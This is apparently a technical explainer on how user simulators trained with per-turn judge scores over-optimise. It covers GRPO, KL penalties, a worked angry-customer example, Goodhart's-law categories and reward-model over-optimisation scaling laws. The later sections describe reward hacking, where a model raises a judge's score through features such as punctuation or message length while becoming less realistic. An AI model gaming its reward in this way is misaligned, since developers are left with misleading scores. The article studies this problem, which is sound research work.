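# Reward over-optimisation in simulated users and agents trained on per-turn scores

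## How simulated users and agents are trained with per-turn scores

A user simulator is a model that plays the human side of a conversation or task, such as a customer writing to a booking agent or a patient replying to a therapist. A simulated agent plays any other actor whose behaviour should look real, such as a driver in a traffic simulation. Developers now train many of these models with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more of a numerical reward for its actions. For simulators, the reward is often built from per-turn scores. Each score rates one turn, meaning one message or action by one party, and developers sum or average the scores. Over-optimisation is training past the point where a rising score still means a better simulator. It is an awkward problem for simulators because they are meant to resemble people, who don't talk to maximise a score.

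### What simulators are for

Most of the demand for simulated users comes from developers of AI assistants, because real users are slow and expensive. *MUSE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of Chinese users and lists three uses for such models: writing synthetic conversations to train on, acting as a practice partner during an assistant's reinforcement learning, and testing the finished assistant. In τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, a language model plays an airline or shop customer with a goal, the agent tries to help, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

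Simulation also has uses outside assistant development. *ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) mentions simulated patients for clinical training, simulated learners for educational technology and simulated personas for social science. Simulation is much older than language models, and *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) places user simulation in a tradition that includes simulations in economics, elections, robotics and self-driving cars.

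### Why a prompted assistant makes a poor user

The cheapest user simulator is an ordinary assistant model with an instruction to play a user. It tends to come out far too agreeable. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people role-play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and ran 31 simulators on the same tasks against the same agent. With GPT-4o as the customer, 49.0% of turns were polite, against 15.3% for people. Only 1.0% of its turns were short, against 29.0%. GPT-4o also expressed uncertainty twice as often as people did, even where the task instructions were unambiguous. (These rates come from matching words and patterns, which is crude, but the gap in politeness is probably too wide for that to explain.)

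The usual explanation is the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. That training favours complete, well-organised, obliging answers, and a role-play instruction doesn't undo it. Naous and colleagues tested this with conversations in which the assistant says it doesn't know the answer to the user's quiz question and asks the user for help. Models prompted to play the user slipped back into the assistant's role and attempted an answer in roughly 20 to 60% of conversations. They were also bad at ending conversations where the real user did, and none scored above 15.3 out of 100 on a measure of this. Larger assistants were not reliably better at any of this. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure in therapy role-play, in which simulated patients start out clinically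 depressed and are thriving a few turns later.

Zhou and colleagues rewrote GPT-5-mini's instructions to reduce the differences they had measured between it and human users, then tested the new prompt on 50 tasks. Some features moved toward the human values, but the overall index of resemblance fell from 70.9 to 64.6 (people compared with other people score 92.7). The experiment was small, and they don't claim that prompting can't work, but correcting a few behaviours by instruction seems to disturb others. Even so, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) finds that role-playing models remain the norm in work that trains assistants on simulated users.

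### From human transcripts to simulated conversations

The alternative is to train a model for the user's role. Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model to predict given examples more accurately. Naous and colleagues took logs of real people talking to ChatGPT and trained a model to predict the person's next message rather than the assistant's reply. From 343,951 conversations they got just over a million examples, each pairing a human message with the conversation so far and a general summary of what the person wanted. They included a special end marker so that the model would learn when people leave. The trained model matched human messages more closely when they started from a base model, which has had no assistant training, than when they started from an assistant.

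Liu and colleagues use the same role reversal but condition the simulator on a much more detailed profile. They draft a profile, simulate the conversation from it, compare the result with the real conversation, have a reasoning model diagnose the differences, and revise the profile. In one example, a lawyer wants scripts for promotional videos but waits until his last message to mention his best material, an arbitration case in which he helped a friend recover 20,000 RMB in wages. The draft profile listed the arbitration case as plain background, so a simulator would likely have revealed it in the first turn. The revised profile marks it as something to withhold.

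Supervised fine-tuning trains a simulated user to reproduce what people wrote, in the proportions in which they wrote it, without rating any user as better or worse. Its weakness is that the simulator learns to write one message at a time from a real human history, whereas in use it has to continue from its own earlier messages. Liu and colleagues found that fine-tuning improved single utterances but left their judge's average rating of whole conversations about the same (0.683, against 0.700 for the untuned model). They use this result to argue for adding reinforcement learning.

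Reinforcement learning needs rollouts, which are complete simulated conversations or episodes, here between the simulator and a fixed assistant. Usually the simulator is fixed and the assistant is trained. No person takes part in a rollout, so human behaviour can influence this stage only through the profile, the model's earlier fine-tuning and whatever does the scoring. The link to human behaviour is even weaker in the work of Abdulhai and colleagues, because their fine-tuning data consisted of conversations between language models, and a language model wrote the patient descriptions.

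### Scoring each turn

The scorer is usually a judge, a language model that assigns the score. Liu and colleagues trained their own on utterances that experts had annotated with scores and reasons. It receives the profile $p_i$, the conversation so far $c_{i,j}$ and the simulator's $j$-th utterance in dialogue $i$, and returns a score $r_{i,j}$. The rubric covers human likeness (does this sound like a real person in tone, slang and sentence structure?), consistency with the profile, and coherence with what came before. Scores in the annotation scheme are 0, 0.5 or 1. The trained judge gave exactly the experts' score 83.3% of the time, with persona consistency the hardest of the three at 79.5%. The reward for the whole dialogue is then a plain average, the sum of these scores divided by $T_i$, the number of messages the simulator wrote:

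$$R_i = \frac{r_{i,1} + r_{i,2} + \dots + r_{i,T_i}}{T_i}$$

Abdulhai and colleagues score something narrower. Their judge, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, receives a persona description and a line of dialogue and decides whether the two are consistent. Each turn earns a reward between 0 and 1. They defined two further measures, one for contradictions between lines and one that quizzes the simulated person's beliefs, but trained on consistency with the persona description because it tracked human ratings best. In the therapy setting the judge agreed with human raters on 88% of items, while the raters agreed with each other on about 75%. (Consistency duly went up after training, in all three of the roles they tried.)

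In one of Abdulhai and colleagues' sample conversations, the persona is Henry, a 47-year-old construction manager who hides frustration behind humour and thinks talking about feelings is a waste of time. He deflects for several turns, and the judge marks every deflection as consistent. After patient questioning, he admits that he is afraid of being exposed as less put together than he pretends to be. The judge marks this as inconsistent because Henry isn't supposed to be vulnerable, but it is fairly ordinary for a guarded man to open up a little under a therapist's questions. The researchers acknowledge more generally that their reward treats identity as static and may penalise justified shifts.

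Per-turn rewards for simulators predate language-model judges. *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators* (Tseng, Dai and colleagues, 2021) trained a dialogue system and a user simulator together. The simulator earned a positive reward in a turn if it gave new information, asked about something new or answered a request correctly, and a penalty otherwise. Simulated conversations succeeded 73.0% of the time with these rewards, compared with 71.6% when both models shared one reward for the finished task and 58.0% before reinforcement learning. A user who never repeats himself helps complete a booking efficiently, which was the purpose of these rewards, but it's not obvious that he is an improvement when the aim is to resemble real users.

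### Updating the policy

The model being trained is called the policy because it assigns a probability to each possible next message. Policy-gradient methods sample outputs from the policy, measure their reward, and adjust the model's parameters to make well-rewarded outputs more probable and badly rewarded ones less probable. Rewards are judged relative to a baseline, so if every conversation scores about 0.7, a score of 0.7 is no reason to change the parameters. An output's advantage is its reward minus the baseline.

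Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Abdulhai and colleagues use, gets the baseline from a second network, the critic, that learns to predict how much reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Liu and colleagues use, does without the critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced it for mathematical reasoning, has the policy produce a group of $G$ outputs for the same starting point and compares them with one another. The advantage of output $i$ is

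$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, the typical spread of the group's rewards. In *MUSE* the group size is four. Suppose four conversations score 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80. Their advantages are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4, so the update makes the kind of conversation that scored 0.80 more likely and the kind that scored 0.60 less likely. In the basic version of GRPO every token (a word or piece of a word) in an output shares that output's advantage. One turn the judge dislikes therefore counts slightly against everything else the simulator wrote in that conversation.

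Because the algorithm divides by the spread of the group's scores, scores of 0.96, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.98 produce exactly the same advantages as the scores above. The push toward the top scorer therefore does not fade as the simulator approaches the maximum, and it disappears only when the whole group ties. The algorithm also does not check whether a higher score still indicates better output. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that current methods "fully TRUST the signal of the reward function", and notes that even a carefully annotated set of mathematical solution steps contained about 20% wrong labels.

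Both algorithms also clip their updates, giving an output no further credit once its probability has moved more than a set fraction from its value when the policy produced it. Clipping keeps individual steps small but doesn't limit how far the policy can move over a few thousand of them.

### The reference model and the KL penalty

Limiting the total distance is the job of the reference model, the model from which reinforcement learning starts (typically the fine-tuned one), kept as a frozen copy. Developers measure how far the policy has moved from it with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

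$$D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. For example, if each turn in the τ-bench politeness figures is treated as either polite or not, with $P$ the simulator (49.0% polite) and $Q$ the people (15.3%), the divergence is 0.31 with natural logarithms. With the two swapped, it is 0.25. The asymmetry is much larger when one distribution gives almost no probability to an outcome that is common in the other.

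To limit this distance, training maximises the expected reward minus a KL penalty, $\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ at 0.04. In a variant that trains in rounds, it also replaced the reference model with the current policy after each round.

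The penalty is optional, and some developers omit it. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops it "for simplicity and memory saving", and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also leaves it out. In both cases a rule can check the answer, so the policy can arguably move far from its reference with little harm if it still gets the mathematics right. This reasoning applies poorly to simulators. If the reference model learned from human transcripts, the penalty is the only term in the objective that keeps the policy close to the full range of human behaviour, including things people do only some of the time. Liu and colleagues list the group size, learning rate and number of epochs for their GRPO stage but no KL coefficient, so it's unclear how closely they held their simulator to its fine-tuned starting point.

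The two stages of the pipeline therefore have different targets. Fine-tuning aims to match a distribution, so if 15% of human turns are polite, a perfect imitator is polite in 15% of its turns. A per-turn score has a best value, and the average over a conversation is highest when every turn reaches it. Henry did not get full marks for persona consistency on every line, and real people presumably would not either. What happens when developers train a model that is supposed to resemble people to get the highest score it can?

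## Why maximising a monotone score ends at an extreme

If the score is monotone, meaning that it never falls as the scored trait increases, the simulator ends up showing as much of the trait as the scale allows. Zhou and colleagues found that prompted simulators lack realistic frustration, so a developer might have a judge rate each turn for frustration and train on the ratings. In a hypothetical case, the judge uses levels from 0 (calm) to 4 (furious), and the score is the level divided by 4. Of human turns, 50% are at level 0, 25% at level 1, 15% at level 2, 7% at level 3 and 3% at level 4, so the average human level is 0.88. A simulator that copied people exactly would average 0.22 per turn, and one that was furious in every turn would score 1.

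### The argument

The case that training will replace the faithful simulator with the furious one has four premises:

1. The score never falls as the trait increases.
2. People show the trait in varying degrees, mostly below the maximum.
3. Optimisation is strong, so training gets close to the best achievable score.
4. Nothing else in the objective holds the trait back.

Expected reward is the average of the scores, weighted by how often the policy produces each output. Moving probability from level-1 messages to level-3 messages therefore raises expected reward, and so does every further move upward, until all the probability is at the top of the scale. If the score levels off partway up, the process can stop anywhere on the flat part. How people behave doesn't affect this process, only whether its end point is a bad simulator.

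Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) make the point more generally in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. If expected reward is the whole objective, the optimal language model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or divides it among texts that tie for first place. Neither better exploration nor a better reward prevents this. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, they argue, nobody would want a model that only produced the single best text.

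Maximising a monotone score has two separate faults. The score is highest at the top of the scale, and maximisation concentrates the simulator on whichever behaviour scores highest. A score that peaked at level 1, close to the human average, would fix only the first fault. Every turn would be mildly irritated, and no simulated user would ever be calm or furious. This kind of problem is usually called Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

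### How well real rewards fit the premises

Some rewards do fall when a trait goes too far. Tang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Simulation of Human Shopping Behavior*, train a simulated shopper that browses screenshots of an online marketplace. One part of its reward goes through the types of action that involve a product, such as clicking, adding to the cart and buying. For each type $a$ it compares the simulator's count in a session, $N_a(\tau)$, with the count in the corresponding real session, $N_a(\tau^*)$:

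$$R_{\text{macro}} = -\sum_a \frac{|N_a(\tau) - N_a(\tau^*)|}{N_a(\tau^*) + 0.1}$$

If the real shopper clicked three times, then five clicks and one click both incur a penalty of about 0.65. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) uses a similar two-sided measure for evaluation. It compares how much of the task information comes from the user and how much from the agent, and the simulator loses points for contributing either more or less than real users do. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a reward that isn't tied to a particular trait. A judge scores how hard it is to tell a simulated response from the real user's, so excessive anger should lower the reward as much as excessive calm, provided the judge can recognise both.

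Even when a reward peaks in the right place, it can push a policy to concentrate on one outcome, as the shopping reward shows. If the real shopper bought nothing, a simulator that buys one item loses 1/0.1, or 10 points. If the real shopper bought one item, a simulator that buys nothing loses only 1/1.1, or about 0.9. The simulator has no advance access to the session it will be compared with, so to maximise this term alone, it should buy an item only when the probability that the real shopper did is above about 92%. A policy that followed this rule would almost never buy anything. Tang and colleagues' trained simulator has a conversion rate of 4.9%, against 13.5% for real shoppers, but the reward probably isn't the main cause, because the rate was already 5.5% after imitation learning.

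People mostly stay below the maximum on many traits that developers score. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) checks simulated conversations for three errors: copying the task description verbatim, repeating an earlier message verbatim, and slipping into the assistant's role. Real conversations pass this check 87.9% of the time and the paper's trained simulator passes 89.8%, so the simulator already scores slightly higher than people. In the same real conversations, a third of user turns only repeat information the user has already given.

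But some traits are close to universal, and a monotone score does little damage there. Gul and colleagues also measure coverage, the share of the task's details that the user eventually mentions. Real users reach 96%, so pushing a simulator towards 100% hardly distorts the total. (It can distort when the details come out, which is a different problem.)

The all-or-nothing optimum is a limit, and a short training run may stop well before reaching it. Still, simulators can get close to a maximum quickly. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2026) trains simulated recipients of financial sales calls, and one of its rewards is a judge's rating of how natural and colloquial each reply sounds. After two epochs on 4,000 caller profiles, the average rating on this training rubric had risen from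 4.46 to 4.97 out of 5, so nearly every reply was getting full marks.

It's hard to say whether that is too much, because Li and colleagues give no rating for real callers. Their rubric scores fillers, pauses, repetition and self-correction, which real people presumably don't produce in every short reply. But they also measured how well the simulator predicts real callers' words. Its perplexity (lower is better) was 17.52 before reinforcement learning and 17.49 after. Perplexity would have risen if the simulator had stopped saying much of what people say, so the shift was probably modest. The test is lenient, though, because the simulator always continues from a real conversation history.

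The premise developers most often try to break is that nothing else limits the trait. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) train a simulator to show 13 difficult behaviours, such as refusing to clarify a request or gradually moving the goalposts. Rewarding only the assigned behaviour would encourage a simulated customer who never clarifies anything. Their reward therefore also covers whether the behaviour comes at a suitable point, whether the conversation sounds natural and whether the customer stays consistent with the task. It also penalises describing the behaviour instead of acting it out.

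This should help, but only as far as the other scores reflect what people do. If the naturalness judge accepts a refusal in every conversation, nothing in the reward makes refusals as rare as they are in real conversations. The combined reward also has a maximum, and Phan and colleagues' written objective for the simulator is expected reward with no KL term, so Korbak and colleagues' point about concentration applies to it.

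### What a KL penalty changes

A KL penalty is the most general way to hold a trait back, since it discourages any departure from the reference model. Its effect on the optimum has an exact form. Written out for a policy $\pi$ and a penalty of strength $\beta$, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x) - \beta\sum_x \pi(x)\log\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

where $x$ runs over possible outputs and $r(x)$ is the score. Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ and dividing by a constant $Z$, so that the results add up to 1:

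$$\pi^*(x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

Rearranging gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(x) = \log \pi^*(x) - r(x)/\beta + \log Z$. When this goes into the objective, the reward terms cancel and leave

$$J(\pi) = -\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) + \beta\log Z$$

The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence is smallest when the two distributions match, so the best policy is $\pi^*$. Statisticians call this an exponentially tilted version of the reference distribution. Outputs with equal scores keep their relative proportions, and higher-scoring outputs become more likely relative to lower-scoring ones.

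In the frustration example, every message at a given level has the same score, so the formula applies directly to the shares of the levels. Suppose the reference model reproduces the human distribution perfectly, which is the most favourable case. The optimum for a single turn is then as follows:

| | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Mean level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and reference model | 50% | 25% | 15% | 7% | 3% | 0.88 |
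| β = 1 | 39% | 25% | 19% | 11% | 6% | 1.22 |
| β = 0.25 | 9% | 13% | 21% | 26% | 31% | 2.56 |
| β = 0.1 | under 1% | under 1% | 3% | 16% | 81% | 3.78 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 4 |

At β = 0.25, each extra level multiplies the odds of a message by about 2.7. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by about 12, which is enough to make fury normal in a population where it previously occurred 3% of the time. Keeping the mean below 1 requires a β of about 2.6, roughly 65 times the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*. At that strength, the score has so little effect that there is no clear reason to train on it.

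GRPO also weakens the penalty, because it divides the rewards by the standard deviation of the group's scores but leaves β unchanged. For a given standard deviation, this has the same effect as multiplying β by it. The human scores in the example have a standard deviation of 0.27, so with groups of single turns, a nominal β of 0.04 would initially act like 0.011. The effective β would fall further as the simulator's turns became more alike.

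Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, the factor $e^{r(x)/\beta}$ is the evidence from the reward, and the trained policy is the posterior. The smaller β is, the more strongly the score counts as evidence. On this reading, the reward and the penalty together define a target distribution that the policy is trained to approximate, so the penalty is more than a safety device added to reward maximisation. They think this explains why models trained with a penalty keep much of their fluency and variety. They also suggest that the method works because it matches a target distribution, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for it.

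The Bayesian reading suits an assistant because the prior is a model that sometimes writes offensive or useless text, and the reward contains information about which outputs people want. The reading suits a simulator much less well. If the reference model already matches people, a high frustration score isn't evidence that a message is more human, and updating on it at any strength makes the simulator worse.

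The penalty is easier to defend when the reference model is wrong in a known direction. Suppose the model is calmer than people, with a mean level of 0.63, and its shares differ from the human shares by exactly the kind of tilt in the formula. Then β = 1 restores the human distribution, while β = 0.25 overshoots to a mean of 2.11. The only difference visible in the training run is that β = 0.25 scores higher. A developer could find the right value only by comparing the output with the human shares, and could then target those shares directly instead. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account gives limited guidance on choosing such settings. I'd make a stronger claim about simulators with no other safeguard: the penalty limits how far the trait drifts but doesn't identify where the drift should stop.

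The penalty coefficient can be very small in practice. Gul and colleagues set β to 0.001, with a reward of up to 2.2 per conversation. The penalty probably did little to keep the simulator from drifting, so most of the restraint had to come from the reward itself.

### What scoring each turn adds

A per-turn score also distorts how a trait develops over a conversation. A customer's frustration over six turns might run 0, 0, 1, 3, 2, 0 as a problem comes to light, the customer loses patience, and the agent fixes it. The per-turn scores for these levels add up to 1.5, while a customer who is furious throughout gets the maximum of 6. The sequence 3, 0, 2, 0, 1, 0 also scores 1.5, although this customer's mood swings make no sense.

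Summing per-turn scores puts no limit on the total anger a simulated user can show, so losing its temper in the fourth turn is never a reason to be calmer in the fifth. The user doesn't build up to anger, because the opening message counts as much as any other, and it doesn't calm down later, because forgiving the agent loses points. Averaging the scores instead removes the incentive to prolong a conversation, but it doesn't change which level of anger scores best in each turn.

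People's anger depends on what has happened so far, and a simulator can model this. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotion management, gives its prompted simulator running values for anger and trust. Each reply from the assistant changes them by a limited amount, normally no more than 8 points. Under the simulator's instructions, a single nice line should not cause a large drop in anger, and large positive shifts normally require several consistent turns beforehand. The rules are hand-written, so the pace of recovery is presumably the designers' guess, but they make the user's mood depend on the earlier conversation, which a per-turn anger score does not.

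A judge that sees the history can supply some of this. One of Li and colleagues' per-turn scores is for coherence, and its rubric penalises an unexplained change of attitude but accepts a caller who keeps refusing a loan, then softens after hearing about a low interest rate. This score would catch the customer with senseless mood swings, but not necessarily the one who is furious throughout, because that customer's attitude never changes. Li and colleagues list the lack of shifts in attitude and emotion during a call as a limitation, which they attribute to their mostly static user profiles.

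A KL penalty may not preserve the build-up of anger, even though a reference model trained on people has learned how anger develops. The persistence of anger can make the distortion worse. Suppose a conversation has two turns, each either calm or angry. In the reference model, the first turn is angry 10% of the time. The second is angry 60% of the time after an angry first turn and 10% after a calm one. Each angry turn scores 1, and β is 0.5.

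If only the opening turn counted towards the reward, the tilt would make it angry 45% of the time. With both turns in the reward, the figure rises to 71%, because an angry opening makes a second angry turn likely under the reference model, so the penalty for that second turn is small. The simulator therefore opens most conversations angrily, although people open calmly nine times out of ten.

### Whole-conversation scores can be monotone too

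There are good reasons to score the conversation as a whole instead of turn by turn. Tang and colleagues point out that real shopping sessions contain noise, such as scrolling too far and immediately scrolling back, and that a simulator learns this noise if it is rewarded for matching each logged action. Rewarding single-step matches also gives the simulator no incentive to get the overall amount of activity right.

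Two of the simulators in the comparison, Shop-R1 and Customer-R1, learned from rewards of this kind. Their click-through rates were 3.2% and 5.5%, against 9.1% for real shoppers, and their sessions averaged nearly 20 steps, against 13.5. A likely reason is that clicks are rare, so the best guess about any single step is usually that the shopper won't click. If a simulator makes the best guess at every step, the session contains far too few clicks. Per-step scoring can therefore end at an extreme, in this case passivity, even when the score is for accuracy.

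A reward that scores a whole conversation can still be monotone. The dialogue-level reward that Liu and colleagues use is an average of utterance scores, so it is highest when every utterance gets the maximum score.

Li and colleagues also score the call as a whole. A second model infers a profile from all of the simulated caller's replies, and the score is the similarity between this profile and the assigned one. This score makes up half of every turn's reward, and its average rose from 84.3 to 92.6 out of 100 during training. A caller can overshoot, for example by sounding so cautious that the inferred profile no longer fits, but until then a more recognisable display of the profile earns more. Real people can go through an entire phone call without revealing much about their personality, but a simulated caller who did so would score low.

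Gul and colleagues' coverage score also depends on the whole conversation, and they note that an easy way to exploit it is to put every detail in the opening message. In conversations of at most six turns, real users gave 56% of the details in the first turn, while two assistants prompted to play users gave 70 to 77%. To discourage simple copying, Gul and colleagues show the simulator only a vague version of the task and score it against a detailed one.

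Another reward, for naturalness, came from a fixed discriminator, a small classifier that reads all of the user's messages and estimates whether they come from a real person. The simulator reached the maximum reward within 75 training steps by writing much longer messages and taking fewer turns. The reward covered the whole conversation and wasn't defined by any particular trait, but it was still monotone in whatever features the classifier associated with people.

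*TRACER* (2026) combines the two levels. It uses session-level rewards and adjusts the update for each turn according to how far, and for how long, the simulated conversation has departed from real behaviour. This changes the size of the update but not its direction, so the method still depends on the session's reward favouring the right behaviour. Accounting for duration seems well suited to the problem of simulated customers who don't recover, because a customer who stays furious for six turns has departed from typical behaviour for much longer than one who loses his temper once.

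The shopping simulator shows most directly what happens when a reward contains both shapes, because Tang and colleagues combine their two-sided count with a monotone term. For each action involving a product, the monotone term adds points according to how closely the product's category matches something the real shopper chose, with purchases weighted more heavily than clicks. No action loses points, so clicking on one more product can raise this term but never lower it.

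Tang and colleagues know that matching scores can be inflated in this way. Agent4Rec, a prompted simulator in their comparison, has an add-to-cart rate of 55.1%, against 15.9% for real shoppers. It still beats their own simulator at picking the same products as the real shopper, scoring 10.7 against 7.2 on F1, which combines precision and recall.

They also varied the weight on the monotone term. At a weight of 1, the average session length was within 0.26 steps of the real one, and F1 was 3.7. At a weight of 1,000, the difference was 2.78 steps and F1 was 7.2. The difference didn't rise steadily with the weight (it was 2.42 steps at 10 and 1.63 at 100), so four settings can't establish how the two are related. The simulator in their main results has the same scores as the one with a weight of 1,000. Its add-to-cart rate was 14.1% after imitation learning, a little below the rate for real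 shoppers, and 20.0% after reinforcement learning, which was above the real rate and further from it.

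## What kind of Goodhart problem this is

People now use "reward hacking" loosely for any training run in which the score improves while the output gets worse. In simulators, the term covers at least three faults. First, the score can have the wrong target. In the furious customer example, maximising frustration would be a mistake even if the score measured it perfectly. Second, the score can be a faulty measure that gives high marks to things people don't do. Third, training can reduce variety, so that each output could pass for a person's but a thousand outputs vary less than a thousand people would.

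### Telling the faults apart

The frustration example can show each fault separately. The simulator trained with a KL penalty of β = 0.25 has the wrong target. Its turns average 2.56 on the scale from 0 to 4, and human readers would agree with the judge that the turns are that angry.

As an example of a faulty measure, suppose the judge treats capital letters and exclamation marks as signs of anger. It would score a simulated customer who writes "THANK YOU, that's PERFECT!!!" as nearly furious, although he is clearly pleased. The simulator could then raise its score by changing only how it types, while keeping the same mix of moods as human customers.

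When the score peaks at level 1 and every turn is mildly irritated, the remaining problem is a loss of variety. The judge scores each message correctly, so the problem can be seen only by comparing turns. Two randomly chosen human turns have the same irritation level 34% of the time, compared with 100% for this simulator's turns.

| | Mean level, rated by the judge | Mean level, rated by people | Chance that two turns share a level |
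|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 0.88 | 0.88 | 34% |
| Wrong target | 2.56 | 2.56 | 23% |
| Faulty measure | 2.56 | 0.88 | 34% |
| Lost variety | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |

The test therefore has three steps. The developer first has people rate a sample of the simulator's turns and checks whether their ratings agree with the judge's. The second step is to compare the average rating of the simulator's turns with the average for real users, and the third is to compare how often two turns match in each group. The judge has to be checked first because, if its ratings reflect punctuation, any later comparison that relies on them will too.

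Real cases can combine problems that the table separates. With no KL penalty, the furious simulator has the wrong target and has also lost its variety. The last step also detects lost variety only in what the raters are rating. If they rate only mood, it would miss a simulator that has a human mix of moods but opens every conversation with the same sentence.

Faulty measures do occur in practice. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue*, Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman (2026) trained models to write the next line of everyday conversations. As the judge's scores rose, the models assigned lower probability to real people's replies.

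### Four ways for a measure to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the standard classification. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. Each possible state $s$ of a system has a true value $G(s)$ and a measured value $M(s)$, and the optimiser keeps only states whose measured value is above some threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds of effect.

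- Regressional: the measure is the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure also selects for lucky noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest one available is probably not the best.
- Extremal: selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The measure may have been a simplification that worked only in the ordinary range, or the relationship itself may change. An instrument that reads too low in very strong winds is one of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples.
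- Causal: the optimiser intervenes on something that correlates with the goal but doesn't produce it. A teacher who changes the grades in the register has raised the measure without teaching anyone anything.
- Adversarial: another agent, with goals of its own, exploits the measure. The usual story is about colonial India, where a bounty on dead cobras supposedly led people to breed them.

A faulty judge can fail in any of these ways. Random errors in its ratings produce the regressional effect. Rewarding the exclamation marks is an extremal failure if they accompany anger in ordinary messages and stop doing so only in the simulator's. Rewarding message length could be a causal failure. Customers who have been through a long ordeal are angrier and also have more to report, so padding a message makes it look angrier to the judge without adding any anger.

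The adversarial kind is harder to apply because it depends on whether a model in training counts as an agent. Manheim and Garrabrant include a case in which a regulator ties an agent's incentive to the measure, and the agent's optimisation produces extremal effects. Training a simulator on a judge's score fits this case if the simulator is an agent; otherwise it is extremal Goodhart. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be of much use, which seems fair here.

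Choosing the wrong target doesn't fit the classification well. All four kinds of Goodhart problem require a measure to diverge from what it measures, but here the two agree: the judge scores the customer's frustration at level 4, and it is at level 4. The case fits better if the goal is realism and frustration is the measure. Prompted simulators are too calm, so among them more frustration goes with more realism until they reach the human level. Beyond that level, more frustration makes them less realistic, which makes this an extremal effect.

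But this stretches the extremal category. Extremal effects are dangerous because optimisation pushes the system into a region nobody has observed, whereas here anyone with a few hundred real transcripts can see where the human level lies. The label also suggests fixing the problem by making the judge accurate for extreme messages, but the judge is already accurate for them.

Lost variety also doesn't fit, but for a different reason. In Manheim and Garrabrant's set-up, the goal gives a value to each state. If a state is one message, no such goal can express the requirement that half of all messages be calm, because that proportion is a property of the whole set of messages. Treating the simulator's whole distribution of outputs as the state solves this. The average score per message is then too simple a proxy for realism, which is extremal Goodhart again, though the category now explains very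 little.

### The experiment with a gold reward model

The best-known measurements of over-optimisation concern faulty measures, and they come from experiments on assistants. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied reward models, which learn from pairs of answers to predict which one a person would prefer. Measuring the true quality of heavily optimised answers would have taken a great many human judgements, so they used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from the labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked how its gold score changed.

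They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the unchanged model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score went on rising. They described the gold score as a function of $d$, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model to the optimised one:

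$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The initial model scores 0 by definition. The constants α and β differ between the methods and between proxies, and this β has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. (It can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite, as Gao and colleagues point out.)

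For best-of-n they didn't have to estimate the divergence. Rank every answer by the fraction $u$ of the model's answers that score below it. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank from 0 to 1, and the best of $n$ has probability density $nu^{n-1}$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density. The average of $\log u$ for the best of $n$ is $-1/n$, so

$$D_{KL} = \log n + (n-1)\left(-\frac{1}{n}\right) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

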